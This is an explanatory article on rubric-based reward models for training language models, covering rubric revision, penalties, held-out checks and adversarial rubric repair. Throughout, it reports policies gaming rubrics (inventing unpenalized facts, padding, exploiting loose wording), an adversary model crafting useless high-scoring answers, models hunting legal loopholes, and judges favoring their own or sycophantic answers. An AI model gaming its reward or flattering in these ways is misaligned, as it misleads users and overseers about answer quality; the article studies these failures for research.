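To rank the best answers more accurately, the team collects strong answers from other models and scores them with the current rubric. A model then compares the top two and adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart, and the process repeats. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows how an eight-billion-parameter policy performed after training on each kind of rubric. Win rates are against a stronger version of the same model.

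| How the team built the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores also rose, and they are better evidence because they are based on physicians' criteria.

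Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two strong answers was better only 47.9 percent of the time, counting ties as errors, up from 40.3 percent for the initial rubrics. The policies still got worse eventually in long training runs, though later than with the simpler rubrics. The method can also miss values that the rubric doesn't list, because it compares only the answers that the current rubric ranks highest. An answer that is excellent in a way the rubric ignores may never be compared.

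### Penalties and longer rubrics

Training rubrics contain few penalties for faults, so an obvious repair is to add some. A broad penalty such as "contains no false statements" or "every part is necessary" can cover faults that nobody foresaw, but two such items barely helped when Ryu and colleagues added them to medical rubrics. A yes-or-no item also gives no credit for fixing only some of the errors it covers, whereas a graded scale can. The scale Ryu and colleagues wrote for correctness runs from 1 for five or more false claims, through 3 for three or four, to 7 for none, so removing one error can raise the score.

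*AMARIS* (2026) adds penalties during training and keeps a record of earlier exploits. If the policy repeats one, the model that revises the rubric is instructed to increase the penalty. This helps against exploits that have already been caught.

Each criterion added to a rubric increases the computation needed to apply it accurately. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges are less accurate when they mark a whole checklist in one pass than when they mark one criterion at a time. With 30 criteria and 16 answers, marking each criterion separately takes 480 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 16. Eight more criteria would bring that to 608. A developer who can't run that many calls has to have the judge mark the longer rubric in one pass, which is less reliable.

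Adding criteria to a rubric also reduces the influence of the existing ones. The general-purpose rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues used had 10.4 criteria on average. If a developer adds eight more with similar weights, each original criterion's share of the total falls from about 10 percent to about 5. A revision that protects one value can therefore weaken several others, unless the developer also raises the weights of the original criteria to match.

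### Checks that stay out of training

Criteria that a developer keeps out of training can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in the training score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected its policies' decline this way. But a value missing from both the training and held-out criteria can still disappear unnoticed.

A judge without a rubric can object to a fault that nobody has listed, but it may not look for one. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) asked three Claude models for free-form verdicts on reports. All three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding, while Haiku passed 83 percent of them and Opus 75 percent. The judges had no instruction to check for completeness. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam marking, found that removing the rubric inflated scores and reduced agreement between judges.

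Those judges assessed one piece of work at a time, but some examiners use comparative judgment, in which markers see two whole pieces and say which is better. A statistical model then places all the work on one scale, typically by assuming that a piece of quality a beats one of quality b with probability e^a/(e^a + e^b). *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Markers can therefore rank whole pieces consistently without a detailed rubric, if they make enough comparisons.

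Consistency doesn't show that judges share the right values. Comparison also has a particular weakness when the judges are models, which Pombal and colleagues found favored their own answers much more when comparing answers side by side than when marking them against criteria. Judges without a rubric did catch the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy. Those judges came from three companies and compared two versions of a policy.

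A check loses some of its value once a developer uses it to choose models. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are equally good and the check has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will then appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is. Retesting on new prompts would reveal this error, but not a bias in the check itself. If the judge scores long answers higher, the developer will tend to pick the version with the longest answers, and a second sample marked by the same judge will confirm the choice.

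Choosing among 20 versions puts much less pressure on a check than training on hundreds of thousands of scored answers. But the pressure adds up if a whole field keeps only the methods that score well on one benchmark. A developer can limit the problem by selecting a model with one check and auditing it with another that uses a different judge and different criteria. Revising the rubric doesn't remove the need for this audit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing rubrics and added penalties can reduce reward hacking but don't directly detect it.

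### Closing gaps or moving the pressure

Optimists expect each revision to close a gap and bring the rubric closer to what its writers wanted, while pessimists expect the policy to find another gap. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both views.

Their system attacks each rubric before training on it. An adversary model reads the rubric and looks for the least useful answer that can still earn a high score. With the rubric hidden, it also gives an honest answer to the same task. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system proposes new criteria and keeps those that favor the honest answer. The adversary then attacks again. The task goes into training after at most two repairs.

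At first, the adversary could successfully attack nearly 99 percent of the rubrics. About a third of the successful attacks contained wrong content that no criterion penalized, and another third exploited loose wording. The adversary still beat some rubrics after the repairs. But the system keeps a repair only if the adversary's useless answer fares worse against the honest one in a new attack, so the remaining loopholes help a useless answer less than the closed ones did.

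Policies trained with the full system also did better. A 27-billion-parameter model trained only on medical tasks gained 6.6 points on a finance and law benchmark, compared with 1.2 points when trained on unrepaired rubrics. The adversary may account for only part of the improvement. In a test with a smaller model, adding it to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics contributed 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained on a medical benchmark. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training by attacking them, and argues that methods such as Rubric Dropout leave the underlying defects in place.

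The strongest evidence that revising a rubric may not stop the loss comes from simulated laws and regulations. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had models look for loopholes in settings such as drug patents and credit cards, and patched the rules after each round. New loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds. Many patches changed the visible terms of a rule but not the mechanism behind the exploit, so later exploits often worked the same way as earlier ones while matching the patched wording more closely. Similar repairs to a rubric could make it look sounder while making its remaining faults harder to see.

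On present evidence, revising the rubric usually produces a better policy than keeping it fixed, but no method has stopped the decline that comes with long training. The two camps disagree mainly about how bad the remaining exploits are. The revision has worked if a policy stops inventing facts and adds a needless paragraph instead, even though it still exploits the rubric. But users may be worse off if the policy replaces obvious padding with confident claims that the judge can't check.

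A revised rubric can add a value nobody has listed only if some answer shows that value and the model comparing answers for the revision ranks it higher for doing so. If Gemma, whose rankings favored sycophantic answers, revised the rubric, it might add flattery as a merit.
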